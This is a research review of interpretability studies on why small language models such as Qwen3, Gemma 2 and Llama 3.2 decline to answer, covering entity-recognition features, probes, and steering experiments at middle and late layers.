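When a model declines to answer, its middle layers appear to detect that something is missing, such as a familiar name, and its last layers turn this into an opening like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Researchers can make models decline more often by shifting hidden states at either depth. But in Qwen3-1.7B, where the evidence on the late stage is most detailed, shifting them in the late layers mainly changes the first word, and about 70% of the resulting replies still go on to give an answer.

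### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of whether a model knows the person or thing it is asked about. They had two Gemma 2 models complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the names in between.

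They then analysed the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and the matching a is its strength. Most strengths are zero for any one hidden state, so researchers can often guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. The vector b is a constant.

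Ferrando and colleagues gave each feature j a separation score:

s_j = (share of known names that activate j) − (share of unknown names that activate j)

Researchers scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown names it was active on from the share of known names, so a feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. To find features that work for any kind of name, they scored players, films, cities and songs separately and kept the feature whose lowest score was highest. They reversed the subtraction to find a feature for unknown names. The best features were in the middle layers, and scores in Gemma 2 2B levelled off after about layer 9 of 26. A feature for known names was active on the song title "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown names was active on the invented title "Turquoise Submarine".

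Adding the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 test questions about unknown names. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so they could have caused the model to decline through a process it doesn't normally use. A second experiment is more convincing because it added nothing to the hidden states. When the researchers changed the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, the model declined far less often.

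The features also affect recall. Some later attention heads carry facts from a name to the answer position, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names. The same signal may therefore make the model more likely to decline and make the facts harder to retrieve.

The autoencoder was trained on the base model, before any chat training, yet its features changed how often the chat model declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused a signal the base model already had.

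### Is declining the default?

Later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, gave a fuller account. Features that promote declining are active by default for chat prompts, but recognising a familiar name suppresses them, so the model answers a question about a famous athlete.

This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't have the fact. Suppose the default pushes towards declining with a strength of 5, recognizing a name reduces that push, and the model declines if more than 2 remains. A famous athlete's name subtracts 4, which leaves 1, so the model answers. A half-familiar name might subtract 3.5, which leaves 1.5, so the model answers again, even though it doesn't have the fact. It then has to produce a plausible answer, which may sound confident.

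Something similar happened when a user asked Claude for a paper by a well-known AI researcher and it named a famous paper that the researcher had not written. Several known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism, because the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

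In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2, removing the unknown-name direction reduced abstentions a lot, while adding the known-name feature reduced them only slightly. A signal that a name is unfamiliar therefore seems to matter at least as much as the absence of a signal that it is known. This evidence fits less well with Kazei's description of Gemma 2 as another model that declines by default.

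### Separating abstentions from wrong answers

Kazei compares three small chat models on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the models' training cutoff and 488 are about later events. The other 153 are about obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. The obscure questions make it harder for a probe to predict failure just by detecting a recent date.

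Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147. It declined only questions about later events. On the obscure older questions it was wrong 102 times and never declined.

The table compares Kazei's best probe with the best classifier that used only the question's text and topic. Both predict whether a model will abstain or give a wrong answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
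|---|---|---|---|
| Share declined, among later-event questions not answered correctly | 37.4% | 55.2% | 97.5% |
| Best probe accuracy | 89.4% | 83.9% | 95.8% |
| Best question-text classifier | 82.0% | 67.6% | 93.6% |
| Gain in percentage points | 7.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| Best layer | 28 of 28 | 19 of 26 | 28 of 28 |

Llama's small gain is weak evidence about its hidden states, because the model declined so often that always predicting an abstention would be right 91.9% of the time. With equal numbers of abstentions and other replies, its probe beat the text classifiers by 18.4 points on PopQA and 25.4 points on TriviaQA.

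The gain for Qwen depends partly on which model grades the answers. When Qwen3-1.7B graded its own, the probe led a classifier based on the question's words by 7.7 points. When a Gemini model with web search regraded them more strictly, the lead fell to 3.9 points. The probe still detects a signal beyond the question, but 7.4 points may overstate it.

In Qwen, the abstention probe improved with depth and peaked in the last block, while the correctness probe peaked at layer 18. Kazei's explanation is that declining, unlike being correct, depends only on the model, so the state that produces the reply must encode whether the model declines.

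### The late signal is mostly an opening word

Kazei applied the unembedding to the abstention direction to see which tokens scored highest. For Qwen, the top ten were all versions of "as", including Chinese equivalents, and the eleventh was "there". Qwen's abstentions nearly always begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The same test gave "Regret", "Formal" and "Alas" for Gemma and "I", "Given" and "As" for Llama.

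Much of what the Qwen probe detects may therefore be available from the output. In a sample of 60 replies, Qwen began all 30 abstentions with a typical refusal opener, but only 3 of the 30 wrong answers. Predicting an abstention whenever the first token is an opener would give a balanced accuracy of 95% on that sample. The probe's balanced accuracy was 87.4% on the larger set. These figures aren't directly comparable because the sets differ, but Kazei compared the probe only with classifiers applied to the question, not with the probability of an opener.

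Kazei tested the direction's effect by steering along it once, at the answer position after the final block. Because normalisation follows, the effect depends on the length of the push relative to that of the hidden state. The hidden state's length is about 1,640 in this model. As the push grows, the normalised state points more closely along the direction, and an opener becomes the top prediction. The table gives the push as a multiple of the hidden state's length, with 30 questions in each group. Negative values are pushes away from abstention.

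| Original reply | Outcome | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Begins with an opener | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Becomes an abstention | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Abstention | Stays an abstention | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstention | Becomes a wrong answer | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Begins with an opener | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
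| Correct | Stays correct | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

A strong push gives almost every wrong answer a refusal opener, but only 30% of the replies become abstentions. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the unmodified model wrongly named Luis Llosa. After the push, the model began with "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez, which is also wrong. About half of the correct answers stayed correct under the strongest push, with the right fact following the opener.

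Kazei got nearly the same result without changing the hidden states. Forcing the model to start with "As" turned 37% of the wrong answers into abstentions, and forcing "No" turned 27%. With 30 questions per test, these rates are indistinguishable from 30%. The late push seems to work by determining the first token, and the model then continues as it would from any other token.

Natural abstentions also begin with "As", but they nearly always end as abstentions. The abstention direction alone can't explain the difference. Hidden states before natural abstentions have an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with that direction, compared with 0.10 before wrong answers. A push of +0.3 raises a typical wrong-answer state to about 0.38, slightly above the natural average, yet only 13% of those replies become abstentions. Something else must keep the model abstaining after the first word, perhaps information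 at earlier positions in the prompt, which attention can still use.

Pushing in the opposite direction mostly turned abstentions into wrong answers. At −0.3, 53% became wrong and only about 7% became right. This suggests that, in this test, Qwen seldom abstained on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

The method also works on Gemma, but probably not on Llama. In Gemma, pushes no longer than the hidden state turned 30 to 40% of wrong answers into abstentions, compared with 3 to 20% for pushes in random directions. A push six times as long as the hidden state raised this to 87%. For Llama, there were only 12 wrong answers to test, and Kazei's largest pushes were about eight times as long as the hidden states. Pushing hard in either direction made Llama decline more, which suggests that the pushes disrupted the model generally.

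### Features of abstentions and wrong answers

Kazei also examined Qwen's last block with a sparse autoencoder that describes each hidden state using 50 of 32,768 features. One feature, number 2191, makes the token "as" more likely. It was active before every abstention. It was also active before 49% of wrong answers, though usually too weakly to determine the first word. Adding it at just under half the hidden state's length made all 30 wrong answers in one test begin with an opener. The probe's direction had to be added at about twice that length to have the same effect.

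These two directions have the same effect on the first token, although they are 81 degrees apart and so look almost unrelated. Kazei found a third direction by directly maximising the probability of the openers, and it was closer to feature 2191 than to the probe. When scaled to about a fifth of the hidden state's length, it produced an opener for 97% of a separate set of wrong answers, compared with 64% for the feature and 29% for the probe's direction. The direction that detects abstentions best is therefore not the most effective at producing their first word.

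The probe can use anything that accompanies an abstention, including features that don't produce the reply's first words. For example, a feature associated with apologies was active before 97% of abstentions, although Qwen's abstentions don't begin with an apology. Adding that feature produced no reply beginning with "Sorry" or "Oops" in 60 attempts.

The same search found no feature that marks wrong answers. The strongest candidate, a feature for prizes and awards, was active before 22% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, which reflects the model's poor knowledge of old film awards. Kazei concludes that a wrong answer is an ordinary attempt to answer in which the fact is missing. The search supports this only weakly, because the autoencoder accounted for about half of the variation in the hidden states. The search also covered only the last block, ten layers after the point where the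 correctness probe worked best.

Kazei then pushed hidden states along the correctness direction at layer 18. With the largest push tested, 17% of wrong answers became right, whether the push was towards "correct" or "incorrect". Five questions accounted for most of the changes across all the tests. On these, the right answer already scored close to the one the model gave, so almost any disturbance could make the model switch to it.

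This null result makes sense if the direction contains no particular fact. One direction can make a model open every reply with "As", but the correct answer changes with the question, from "Rod Steiger" for one to "Willy Brandt" for another. The edits by Ruscio and Thompson could make the correct tokens rank first because they used a different direction for each question, chosen with knowledge of the answer.

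### Why does Qwen guess where Llama declines?

On PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B declined 1.7% of the questions and Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9%, although both got about 16% right. Kazei infers that Qwen attempts an answer by default and declines mainly when a question appears to concern events after its cutoff, while Llama declines by default.

Training after the initial text-prediction stage is a likely cause. Llama 3's developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly and trained it to decline them. Kazei notes that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no equivalent stage. The difference is less clear for Gemma, because Ferrando and colleagues quote a passage in the Gemma 2 report about training data that encourages refusals in order to reduce made-up answers.

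Gemma's results also make it hard to treat the default as a fixed property of a model, because the kind of question evidently matters too. Gemma declined more than half of the later-event questions that it failed to answer correctly, but at most a handful of the PopQA and TriviaQA questions. Qwen may also have known-name features in its middle layers, where Kazei did not look for them, and those features could explain why it doesn't decline obscure older questions.

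Llama also has a much larger correctness signal than Qwen. The table shows by how many percentage points the correctness probe beat the best question-text classifier on samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect replies. The first three rows count abstentions as incorrect, and the last row leaves them out.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | not tested |
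| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, attempted answers only | 20.8 | 17.7 |

The last row shows that Llama's probe was not just detecting abstentions. Model size doesn't explain the gap either, because Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model. Llama's probe also transferred better between question sets. When Kazei fitted it on one of the three sets and tested it on the other two, it kept 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common outcome. The Qwen and Gemma probes did worse on average than always making that guess.

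Kazei suggests that training Llama when to decline gave it a clearer internal signal of which questions it can answer correctly. That is possible, but the two model families also differ in their original training data, and no experiment has varied only the abstention training. The baselines also leave out output confidence. Carmichael found that controlling for confidence removed most of the probe's signal in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, so Llama's output probabilities might also provide much of its advantage here.

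### Steering abstention from the middle layers

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found the strongest effects much earlier in the network. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, and built pairs of questions that differ only in whether there is a reason to abstain. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one, changing "Pride and Prejudice" to "Starlight Reverie" in a question about who wrote the novel. For ambiguity, they removed a detail, such as the year in a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale*.

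The steering vector for each reason had length 1 and came from 64 pairs. Adding or subtracting it at one layer at a time, while the model answered new pairs, worked best around layers 19 and 20. Vectors in random directions had no consistent effect.

Subtracting the missing-knowledge direction made the model invent answers. When asked about the last no-hitter by the "Eco Tough-Guys", the unmodified model replied that this was not a recognised baseball team, while the modified model gave the date June 15th, 2023. Adding a direction made the model decline more unanswerable questions, but also more answerable ones. These directions therefore influence how readily the model abstains without improving how well it distinguishes the two kinds of question.

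Directions built from unrelated sets of answerable and unanswerable questions had smaller effects than those built from matched pairs. This supports using matched pairs, although the matched-pair directions had an advantage because the test questions came from the same construction process.

The directions for the two reasons for abstaining, ambiguity and missing knowledge, partly overlap. They had a cosine of 0.16 at their most effective layers, compared with about 0.02 for random directions in a space of this size. The overlap is small, but a push of 16 units along the ambiguity direction, the size Itai and colleagues mostly used, also moves the state about 2.6 units along the missing-knowledge direction. In one test, subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model name an author for the national anthem of "Pineworth", an invented country it had previously said was not real.

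### How the middle and late findings fit together

The conflict between Kazei's findings and those of Itai and colleagues is smaller than it looks, partly because Itai and colleagues did not analyze the final layer's output. Kazei's direction merely reflects the output tokens, and Itai and colleagues note that earlier work on refusal also excluded late layers to avoid such directions.

Their pushes also had the same length at every layer, so they would have less effect in late layers if hidden states grow with depth. In Qwen3-1.7B, the state after the last block is about 1,640 units long, and Kazei needed a push of 500 to give half the wrong answers an opener. If the states in Qwen3-4B are of similar length, a push of 16 near the end would be only about 1% of the state's length. Using a fixed push therefore probably overstates the advantage of the middle layers, though they may still be the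 best place to intervene.

The strongest evidence that the middle-layer directions do more than select the opening words of a reply comes from Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode. In this mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it replies, so the first token after the prompt does not begin the abstention. The effects across layers were nearly the same with and without reasoning (correlations of 0.94 and 0.93). After one push towards ambiguity, the model wrote in its reasoning that the question was ambiguous, then asked the user which bill they meant.

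Probes on Llama 3.1 8B can also predict abstention when the reply doesn't open with it. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) had the model discuss each question before answering or declining, and fitted probes to its activations at the last prompt token. The probes made a prediction only when they were confident, which was on 44% of the questions in SelfAware and more than 15% of those in a similar set. These predictions were right over 90% of the time. Some of this success may come from recognising the type of question, a known problem with SelfAware. Whether middle or late layers worked better depended on the task and dataset.

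Together, these results suggest a sequence. The middle layers assess whether the model recognises the name and whether the question is clear. Attention carries the result to the answer position, where the last layers raise the logit of a suitable first word if the reply is to begin with an abstention. A push in the middle layers changes the assessment, so it can influence the whole reply. A push after the last block comes too late to change the assessment, so it influences the rest of the reply only through the first word.

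Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, propose a similar order, but with the model committing to refusal earlier and then specifying why. They compared abstentions with refusals of harmful requests in three chat models and retrained versions of each. The directions for the two behaviours were most alike between 25% and 50% of the way through the network, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. Features specific to each reason appeared mainly in later layers. But the similarity in the middle layers doesn't show that the model has already committed to refusing, since the shared part of the directions could also represent a problem with the request.

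Other comparisons found less overlap between abstaining and refusing a harmful request. Itai and colleagues report a cosine of only 0.19, and *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the two did not depend on the same dominant direction. How the questions were chosen may explain much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues kept only cases in which every model declined both problem questions and answered both ordinary ones, so their directions reflect both the kind of question and whether the model declined it. Itai and colleagues chose questions by their content, whether or not the model declined them.

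Kazei leaves pushing at earlier layers to future work, which would test the proposed sequence directly. If the sequence is right, pushing Qwen3-1.7B's middle layers towards missing knowledge should activate feature 2191 and turn far more than 30% of wrong answers into abstentions. Blocking that feature at the same time should change how the abstentions begin, but the model should still decline to answer in many of its replies.
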